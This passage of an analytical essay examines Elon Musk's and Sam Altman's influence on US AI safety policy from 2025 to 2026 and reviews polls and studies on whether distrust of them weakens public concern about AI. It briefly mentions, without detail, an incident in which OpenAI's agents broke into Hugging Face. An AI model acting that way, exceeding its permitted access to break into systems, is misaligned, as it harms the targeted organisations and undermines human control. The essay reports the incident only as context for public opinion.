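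Musk spent the next four months leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that Trump created to cut federal spending and staff. In February news outlets reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. The agency housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models and was little more than a year old, so nearly everyone there was a recent hire. The agency dismissed far fewer people, and the institute survived. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, dropping the word "safety". Officials were dismissing recent hires throughout the government, and no published document shows that Musk targeted the institute, though he is not known to have tried to protect it either.

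Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump within a week. They quarreled over Trump's tax and spending bill, which Musk called an abomination because it would add to the national debt. The House version would also have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This would have blocked laws like SB 1047, which Musk had supported less than a year earlier, yet the AI clause played no noticeable part in his campaign against the bill. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

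In July, while he and Musk were still estranged, Trump signed an order against "woke AI". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and politically neutral. Of all Musk's ideas about safe AI, truth-seeking most clearly became federal policy, but it does not address loss of control. Trump and Musk had made up by November, when Musk dined at the White House, and by early 2026 Musk was giving millions to Republican candidates again.

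### Altman's move toward Trump

In 2016, Altman wrote that Trump's campaign was chilling to anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s. He gave money to Democrats for years, including $200,000 in 2023 toward Biden's re-election. After Trump won in 2024, Altman gave $1 million to the inauguration.

The day after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend $500 billion on American data centers. Altman told Trump the companies couldn't have done it without him. He wrote soon after that watching the president more carefully had changed his perspective, and that he wished he had done more of his own thinking. Musk, who was then working for the president, wrote on X that the companies did not have the money.

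Most large companies try to get on with whoever is in power, so Altman's conduct is unremarkable. OpenAI needed land, permits and electricity, and his access was useful because the government agreed to help with construction. Altman isn't known to have asked Trump to keep any part of the order he had praised. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that officials met 24 technology companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that December to plan wider use of AI in government science.

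Altman says he obtained safety terms in one case. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. News Central TV's *OpenAI Signs New Pentagon AI Deal* reported that the agreement bars domestic mass surveillance and keeps humans responsible for the use of force. The administration had cut off Anthropic hours earlier, after Anthropic refused to give up similar limits. Altman later admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI renegotiated some of the wording. OpenAI published only parts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell how firm the limits are.

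#### Brockman's donations

Brockman is OpenAI's biggest political donor. In August 2025 he and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that favors a single national AI policy over a patchwork of state laws. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year and gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main fund. He used his own money rather than OpenAI's, but told *Wired* that he saw the donations as serving the company's mission. Altman was not among the announced donors.

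Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored a bill requiring the largest developers to have safety plans for disasters such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Brockman's side was trying to stop the states from acting before there was a national law, though a person can reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state laws. This was an odd use of Brockman's money, since he had co-written two years earlier that superintelligence would need something like a nuclear inspectorate.

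In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that passed them. OpenAI nevertheless began promoting state rules it favored. By May 2026 it had the White House's permission to do so, according to people who spoke to Semafor.

### The order Trump refused to sign

The administration became more interested in safety in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted access to it. On May 5 the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Musk's company was thus cooperating with an institute that had been threatened by dismissals while he was running DOGE.

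Trump planned to go further with an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Musk and Altman were on the guest list for the signing on May 21, according to Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026). Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

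Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributed Trump's reversal to a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as his AI adviser, along with calls from Musk and Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the order. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

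If Musk did help stop the order, this would be the plainest contradiction in his political record, because he would have used his access to block a weaker version of what he had asked the governors for. He denies it. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, adding that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Meta said that Zuckerberg also talked to Trump only afterwards. The accounts that contradict them come from unnamed people, though several news organizations heard much the same thing. Axios placed the conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which doesn't show whether Trump had already decided. Even by his own account, Musk did not know what was in the most important federal AI safety measure in more than a year, on the day he was invited to see the president sign it.

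Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. Fortune (2026) reported that it was still voluntary and gave the government only 30 days to review a model.

In July Musk proposed instead that leading companies test one another's models and talk every few weeks about safety, with the government stepping in only if a company ignored a problem that the others had found. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He repeated the plan in September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. There he compared it to the age ratings that Hollywood adopted to head off government censorship, and acknowledged that Congress might eventually create a regulator, 李 wrote in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*.

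The companies could start without waiting for a legislature. But Musk's whole argument in 2017 was that government must act before something went wrong, and by 2026 he wanted it to act last. He had an AI company by then. He had also worked inside the federal government, which may have lowered his opinion of its competence.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed what Trump called a "morally binding" agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk came for xAI, which signed as part of SpaceX, and Brockman for OpenAI, while Altman was in California presenting new products. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists four layers of oversight:

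1. controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
2. an internal team with the power to check those controls
3. an outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share what works, which is close to what Musk had proposed in July. They did not agree to test each other's models.

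None of the four layers slows development. Aristegui Noticias noted in *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all been calling for slower development two weeks earlier. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page pact amounted to an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text vaguely mentions possible future laws.

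The accord calls for an outside auditor, which Biden's order did not require. But companies had to obey the order, while those that break the accord face no stated penalty.

| Decision | What Musk wanted | What Altman or OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order, October 2023 | An independent referee | Licenses for the most capable models |
| Trump's repeal of it, January 2025 | No known request | No known request |
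| Proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | No known position on the ban | Federal protection from state laws |
| Testing order, May 2026 | Denies having opposed it | In favor |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Testing by competitors, with government as a last resort | Slower development and an international body to oversee it |

The timing suggests that events did more than friendships to produce federal safety policy. Musk's influence was greatest in early 2025, when the government was dismantling such policy. The government began to rebuild some of it after Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, when many voters were also demanding it. Musk and Altman's access may have helped keep the new measures voluntary, but the evidence is mostly the disputed reports about May.

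### Jokes, insults and feuds

Musk's warnings about AI are useful only if listeners can tell that he means them, and he has often made that difficult. He told the All-In Summit that AI might take over military systems and order the launch of a nuclear weapon. Asked at the same event whether AI would destroy humanity, he said that he didn't want to disappoint anyone, but we would all die one day anyway, according to Haberler's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026). Two months earlier he had described moving from fear to optimism and advised people to "look on the bright side", The News International reported.

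People joke about things that frighten them, so his jokes don't show that he isn't afraid, but they give listeners who would rather not worry a good excuse not to.

凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reported that Musk also mocked OpenAI and Anthropic at the summit for telling people that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like. The same criticism applies at least as well to Musk, who put the risk at 10 to 20% in 2025 and sold SpaceX shares to the public in June 2026.

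His treatment of Anthropic has been especially changeable. In February 2026 he called its AI "misanthropic and evil", accusing it of bias against white people, Asians and men. By July he was praising Amodei's principles. In September he shared Amodei's essay on slowing down with the comment that Amodei was right, then explained that he agreed about the danger but not necessarily about the remedy. In November he mocked the company again. The September distinction was reasonable, but the February attack is harder to excuse, as is his description of OpenAI's safety team as "jackasses". He says humanity depends on the work of safety researchers, and his own company has had trouble hiring them.

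Musk's feuds have also got in the way of what he was asking for. Soon after the governors' meeting in 2017, Zuckerberg called predictions of doom irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In 2023 the two men discussed having a cage fight while they were both advising the Senate on AI. Musk's quarrel with Altman is more serious. In January 2026 Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, citing a post that linked it to deaths. Altman replied that more than 50 people had died in crashes related to Tesla's Autopilot. Both men raised real safety questions, but in a way that invited readers to take sides between two billionaires.

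Musk's plan for companies to test each other's models requires these people to trust one another. He told The Economist that he and Altman would "set aside our personal differences for the good of the world" if they had to talk. But xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon already share information about threats. The forum falls short of what Musk wants because its members don't exchange unreleased models, but joining would be an easy first step.

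### Whether Musk helped or hurt the cause

Musk could reach audiences that few scientists could, including the governors, Fox News viewers and three or four heads of government. His warnings also stayed with some of the conservatives who heard them. On September 9, 2026, Republican Senator Ted Cruz told the daytime television program *The View* that Musk had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and that his own reaction had been "Holy crap", according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Cruz was giving a largely liberal audience an estimate from a man Republicans trusted.

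Musk got Cruz's attention with the estimate but did not change the senator's policy. In 2025, the year he heard it on his podcast, Cruz led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI, though he voted to drop the idea once it had clearly failed.

Musk also doesn't deserve much credit for the conservatives who now want stricter rules. Kahn reported that more than 60 Trump supporters, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter in May 2026 asking the government to test and approve powerful models before release. Bannon, one of Musk's fiercest enemies on the right, has called for his deportation. Many people in this movement worry about jobs, children and religion, and they distrust AI partly because men like Musk are building it.

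The complaint that Musk makes the issue easier to dismiss is older than his alliance with Trump. In *Apocalyptomania*, a reply to the 2017 speech, the philosopher Don Howard argued that Musk's alarmism made prudent policy harder. He reasoned that if people treat extinction as an infinite loss, even a minute chance of it outweighs every benefit, so they could never justify inventing anything, since any invention might conceivably end in disaster. This objection is sound against anyone who argues from tiny probabilities, but Musk was claiming a substantial risk. Howard also made an early version of the distraction argument. He was confident that nobody was trying to build a general AI, but OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded, and DeepMind were both trying to at the time.

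Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many of their claims poorly supported. They call the alliance between Musk and Trump perhaps the most striking case of such thinking meeting political power, and they worry that famous technologists give alarming claims unearned authority. But the alliance is weak evidence that fear of extinction was shaping policy, since Trump repealed the main safety order within hours of taking office. They also say that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the center of American policymaking, but Andreessen has campaigned against AI safety rules for years.

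Their mistake shows a drawback of Musk's politics. Outsiders can easily assume that the technologists around Trump all held the same view of AI, when some feared it and others wanted to remove every restriction on it. Musk gave money, time and publicity to an administration that mostly followed the second group, and he seldom said in public where he disagreed.

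## What surveys and studies show about public opinion

The complaint that Musk makes the danger of AI easier to dismiss is a claim about public opinion, and it mixes up three questions. The first is whether famous technologists made the risk widely known, and there is fairly good evidence that they helped. The second is whether people trust them, and there is plenty of evidence that most Americans don't. The third is whether distrust of them has made people worry less about AI. This matters most to anyone who wants AI to be safe, but nobody seems to have tested it properly.

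### How the risk became widely known

Most technological risks become famous after an accident. In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and several colleagues proposed a general account of how this happens, which they called the social amplification of risk. The process begins with a signal, such as an accident or a warning. Journalists, scientists, officials and friends pass the signal on, and each can strengthen or weaken it by choosing what to repeat. People react to the version that reaches them, and their reactions can lead to new laws, lost sales or distrust of similar technologies. Public alarm can therefore be much larger or smaller than the physical damage. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but badly hurt the American nuclear industry.

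People came to see AI as a danger without an accident to prompt it. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied Kasperson's framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that people who connected AI with risk mostly meant existential risk, and that this idea became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They credit the change to public statements by experts, whom they call the "real movers" of public perception.

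The dates are consistent with Musk having influenced opinion about AI. He made his remark about summoning the demon in October 2014, and that December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Neri, 2020) discusses both men's warnings alongside the comics, television shows and films that had already portrayed machines as dangerous. But Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had also come out in the summer of 2014, and a study of Twitter can't separate Musk's effect from Hawking's or the book's. Twitter users were also not a representative sample of the public.

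Talk of extinction did not take over the whole conversation about AI either. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) analyzed about 200,000 posts that 33,000 people wrote in February 2017 under tags such as #ai and #bigdata. Software that counts emotional words found much more positive feeling than negative. Many of these users worked in technology, which probably made them more cheerful about it than most people. The researchers compared them with 30 "AI influencers" from a list by IBM, who were more negative but still positive overall. Musk was on the list, along with academic researchers such as Joanna Bryson and Murray Shanahan, so the researchers counted him as an expert.

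Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, criticizes people like Musk and Hawking as "expanding experts", who earned authority in one field and used it in another where their knowledge was questionable. He traces their warnings between 2014 and 2018 from the press into government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that AI specialists were largely absent from these debates and recommended that governments bring them in.

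This complaint was reasonable about who got quoted but weaker about what they said, because some specialists were worried too. Stuart Russell, for example, had been warning about loss of control since 2014. Since Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023, nobody can fairly say that only outsiders have this fear. Still, if Galanos is right about the documents, Musk's fame spread the idea to places the specialists had not reached.

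A small study from March 2026 suggests that the person who first tells an audience about a danger may matter a lot, because newcomers to the subject seemed easier to sway than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

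These people had chosen to attend a talk about the end of the world, and there was no comparison group, so the numbers are weak evidence of public opinion. The pattern is still plausible, because Musk introduced the idea to millions of people in 2014, and far fewer are hearing it for the first time now.

### Whether people trust Musk and Altman

Americans have little confidence in technology executives in general. In November 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 33% of adults had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group it asked about (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). That included 4% who had a great deal of confidence and 29% who had a fair amount (Fingerlakes1.com, *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds*, 2026). A month earlier, Johnson wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues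 Could Impact the Midterms* (2026) that most voters didn't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

Low trust extends beyond AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust in different groups to use AI responsibly, meaning the share of people who trust a group minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored −14, better than large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) and Hollywood (−27). Respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends. A poor rating for Musk or Altman therefore doesn't by itself show that people are reacting to anything he said about extinction.

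Three polls from 2026 asked about Elon Musk and Sam Altman by name. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked whether people had a favorable or unfavorable view of Musk. Verasight asked how favorable people's opinions were of several technology executives, and reported the results for Musk in *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) and for Altman in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026). CNBC and Generation Lab asked young adults whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI", according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026).

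| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Musk | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | January 8–10 | 1,133 adult citizens | 34% favorable, 54% unfavorable | – |
| Verasight | April 21–23 | 2,000 adults | 34% favorable, 47% unfavorable | 18% favorable, 28% unfavorable |
| CNBC and Generation Lab | Published in August | More than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 | 30% trust, 70% don't | 31% trust, 69% don't |

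Musk's ratings were worse in YouGov's January poll than in Verasight's April poll, but the questions differed. Verasight let people answer "neither favorable nor unfavorable", and 16% did. YouGov didn't offer that option, and it conducted its poll during the scandal over Grok's sexualized images.

Altman seems less unpopular than Musk mainly because fewer people know him. In the Verasight survey, 31% of respondents were unfamiliar with him, compared with 2% for Musk. Among people who had a favorable or unfavorable opinion, 42% liked Musk and 39% liked Altman, a difference too small to mean much.

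Opinions of Musk are also more mixed than his totals suggest. When YouGov asked people to pick words that described him, 36% chose "corrupt" and 34% "impulsive", but 32% chose "a visionary" and 27% "brilliant".

CNBC's poll is the most relevant of the three because it dealt specifically with AI, and it allows a rough comparison between executives who warn of extinction and those who don't. Satya Nadella, who said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up, did best with 35%. Altman and Musk came next, followed by Mark Zuckerberg at 29%, Sundar Pichai at 26%, Dario Amodei at 24% and Alex Karp of the defense contractor Palantir at 19%, TechSpot reported. The ranking suggests no clear link between warnings and trust, since Amodei, who warns of extinction, scored below Nadella, but Musk, who also warns of it, scored above Zuckerberg.

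Amodei's score is probably low because some of the young people surveyed had never heard of him, and most people don't trust a stranger with something important. For each executive whose two figures both reports give, "trust" and "don't trust" add up to 100%, so respondents who didn't know an executive presumably had to choose one or were left out of the total. Amodei's company, Anthropic, does much better in a poll about companies. It ranks 15th among the 100 most visible brands in America in this year's Axios Harris Poll, and OpenAI ranks 68th, according to Axios.

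#### What people said into the microphone

Polls with fixed answers can't show whether people notice the contradiction between warning about AI and building it. Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults answer questions aloud between March 23 and April 3 for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), then transcribed and sorted their answers. In one question, the firm quoted Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk" and a much greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?"

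Most did not. Several people pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the thing he warned about. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to handle it. When the firm asked about AI in general, a few people said that even its builders didn't seem to feel in control.

The question about Musk is leading. It presents two of his most alarming statements and then asks whether he should manage the danger, which suggests that somebody has proposed putting him in charge. If Slingshot asked its questions in the order in which it published them, it had also just told people that his company owns Grok and that Grok had made sexualized images of women and children. A neutral question might have produced a smaller majority. The unprompted remarks are better evidence, but they came from only "several" of the 1,087 people surveyed. Slingshot's survey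 shows that some ordinary people see the contradiction, but not that most do or that seeing it makes them less afraid of AI.

### Whether distrust has reduced concern

Distrust of a man who warns about AI could make people either more or less worried about it. Someone who thinks Musk is a liar may decide that the danger is another of his lies. Someone else may believe in the danger and fear it more because a man like Musk is building AI. Suppose that, of 100 people who distrust him, 10 stop worrying for the first reason and 15 start worrying for the second. A pollster would find five more worried people and might conclude that his reputation had not harmed the cause, although it had put off ten potential allies.

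Polls show at least that dislike of these men has not made Americans relaxed about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported more concern than excitement. Opinion can also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

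Comparing the parties gives a slightly better test, because Democrats turned against Musk. In NBC's polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%. If people dismissed AI's dangers because they disliked Musk, Democrats should now be less worried than Republicans.

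| 2026 poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effects on society to be negative (YouGov, January) | 48% | 45% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI (likely voters, September) | 80% | 73% |
| Expect AI to harm their career opportunities and wages (Axios) | 40% | 32% |
| Say their opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year (Axios) | 35% | 44% |

The gaps between the parties are mostly small. The three-point difference in January is well within the margin of error, and independents were more pessimistic than either party, at 54%. The September figures come from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken a week after Jacob Coxon resigned. Overall, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. The poll didn't specify what people would have to give up for safety, so the result probably overstates how much they would sacrifice for regulation.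 But it shows little sign that Democrats have stopped caring about safety.

OpenAI's reputation followed a similar pattern. In 2024 its score in the Axios Harris Poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, so most of the change probably had little to do with Altman's move toward Trump. Anthropic, which had quarreled with the Trump administration, had a gap of only one point. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured some Republicans, which would explain why they became less worried and fonder of most AI companies.

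#### Why these comparisons can't settle the matter

Democrats distrust OpenAI more than Republicans do and also worry somewhat more about AI, but this doesn't establish that the distrust caused the worry. The worry could easily have caused the distrust, since people who already fear AI have good reason to dislike those selling it, or something else may cause both. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and that only 20% of them trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Young people have reasons for both views, such as the shortage of entry-level jobs, that are unrelated to Musk's or Altman's character.

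Trends over time have the same weakness, because they fit several explanations. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose again. Musk was working for Trump in the year of the low point, so his politics could have discredited the warning. Altman's assurances at the time that things would go well could also explain the drop, as could millions of people having got used to chatbots that did them no obvious harm.

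Most of these polls also ask about AI in general, and people can worry about jobs without thinking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The University of Zurich experiments on distraction had similar results. So if warnings about extinction move few people, this may be as much because of the subject as because of the men giving them.

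### The nearest thing to a test

No published experiment seems to have presented people with the same AI warning attributed to Musk, Altman and a scientist. The closest evidence comes from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

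In the first round, the script's case for worrying about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious removed the three names and told the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change made the script considerably more persuasive, and that what had sounded like fearmongering now seemed real.

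Musk's warning had less effect on conservatives than on liberals, even though conservatives think much better of him. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people simply believed the billionaires they like. Conservatives may have heard an argument for regulation and resisted it regardless of the speaker. Perhaps liberals also found the warning more believable because it went against the interests of someone with a product to sell. The script named three men at once, so it is impossible to tell how each one affected the response.

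The result also calls for caution because the groups were small and Engagious didn't assign people at random to hear one script or the other. The second script differed in other ways too, for example by including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm wanted a message that would win support for safety rules, so it didn't need to isolate the effect of a name. Its most useful finding may be that participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true more widely, Musk could make extinction sound silly without much reducing support for regulation.

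#### What other research says about messengers

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written a piece about atomic submarines, while others read that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. The credible sources changed more minds at first. About four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the argument but forgot where they had read it. Later researchers could reproduce this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions. If it applies to AI, a warning from someone people distrust may fail to persuade them at first but still influence them later.

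*When do sources persuade*, a more recent paper on credibility and opinion change, finds strong evidence that the source matters in studies where the source is a politician from the listener's own party or the other one. Since 2024, Musk has been enough like a politician for this finding to be relevant to him, but Altman, whom nearly a third of Americans don't know, has not. A warning of danger also differs from a policy endorsement, because people who dislike the speaker may still prefer not to risk ignoring the warning.

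### Musk's politics and Tesla's sales

The best measurement of what Musk's politics cost him comes from Tesla sales. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Tesla's sales changed differently in Democratic and Republican counties after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. It uses monthly registrations of electric and hybrid vehicles in American counties from March 2020 to April 2025.

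This kind of comparison normally assumes that, without Musk's politics, sales in both kinds of county would have changed in parallel. The economists found that the assumption failed, because Tesla sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones before the purchase. A simple comparison would have given the wrong answer, so they tried two other methods.

One method was to assume that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The researchers compared a hypothetical county where everyone votes Democratic with one where everyone votes Republican. Before October 2022, monthly Tesla registrations per 10,000 vehicles grew by about 0.15 more each month in the Democratic county than in the Republican one. Afterwards, they grew by about 0.05 less, a change of about 0.2 a month.

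The other method compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid vehicles in the same counties. This controls for any change in Democrats' taste for such cars in general, and with this method the earlier trends did run parallel.

The two methods gave similar answers. Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million sales by April 2025, and without Musk's partisan conduct it would have sold 67 to 83% more cars over the period. (Both figures assume that his politics had no effect on Republican buyers, which the economists support with several surveys.)

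By the first method, sales of other electric and hybrid vehicles rose by about 0.98 for every Tesla sale lost because of Musk's conduct. Democrats gave up his brand but stayed interested in electric cars. Opinion about AI could work the same way. A liberal who can't stand Musk might refuse to use Grok but still worry about superintelligence because of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. That would fit the polls, in which Democrats strongly dislike Musk and are at least as worried about AI as Republicans.

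The comparison is imperfect because buying a Tesla gives Musk money and tells the neighbors something about the buyer, whereas believing a warning does neither. Tesla buyers also had their own reasons for wanting an electric car and could switch to another brand, while someone who has heard about extinction only from Musk may drop the idea altogether. The study would also be hard to repeat with opinions about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so a later change in Democrats' views could be a reaction to either event.

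A set of surveys reached similar conclusions about Tesla by asking people directly. PsyPost's *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* describes four of them, carried out between November 2023 and March 2025 with about 500 to 700 people each. The researchers randomly assigned people to say how likely they were to buy either an "electric vehicle" or a "Tesla". From May 2024 they also asked people to rate Musk's warmth and competence. Gillingham and colleagues report that Musk's public persona reduced liberals' interest in Teslas without raising conservatives'. They attribute this to a general tendency to reject things for one disliked feature more readily than to adopt them for one liked feature.

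If people responded to Musk's AI warnings as they did to his cars, he would have lost support among liberals without gaining any from others. Engagious found nearly the opposite, though with weaker methods. The Tesla surveys have a limitation too, because they randomly assigned the product but not respondents' opinions of Musk. People who disliked him may have differed from the others in ways that affected their answers.

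### An experiment that could answer the question

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Participants would all read the same short warning that AI might wipe out humanity, randomly credited to Musk, Altman, a scientist such as Hinton, or nobody. Random assignment would make the groups similar in politics, age and fear of AI at the start, so any later difference too large to be chance would come from the name. All three men have said something close enough to this warning that the researcher would not need to invent a quotation.

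The study would need a fifth group that read no warning. Without it, the researcher could learn whether Musk persuades fewer people than Hinton does, but not whether Musk's warning does harm. If people who read Musk's warning ended up less worried than the fifth group, his critics would be right that he should have kept quiet. If they ended up more worried than that group but less worried than Hinton's readers, his warning would still help, though less than Hinton's.

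The researcher should ask about party before showing the warning, so that the name can't influence the answer. Afterwards participants would say how worried they were and whether they supported policies such as government testing of powerful models. Worry and policy support need separate questions because Engagious found that people could support the policies without being afraid. Results for each party also matter, since Musk might raise concern among Republicans and lower it among Democrats by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged.

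Such a study would need roughly 1,570 people in each of its five groups, or about 7,850 in all. This is fairly large, but smaller than the three distraction experiments combined. It would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups at the usual level of statistical significance, assuming about half of one group say they are very worried. If the sample were split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, the study would have the same chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the parties in how they responded to a name. Detecting a five-point difference between the parties would take four times as many people.

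The researcher could also tell some of the people who read the warning from Musk or Altman that the speaker runs a company that builds AI. This would show whether that fact discredits the warning or makes it more alarming, and would require two more groups, or about 3,100 more people. The researcher could then question everyone again a month later to see whether a warning from a distrusted man becomes more persuasive once people have forgotten who gave it.

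Even a good experiment would measure only how people react to reading one paragraph once, while Musk has been giving his warning for twelve years. Only 2% of Americans don't know who he is, and many Americans have already reacted to what he says about AI. Altman's name would make a cleaner test, because the researcher could compare people who know who he is with the many who don't.
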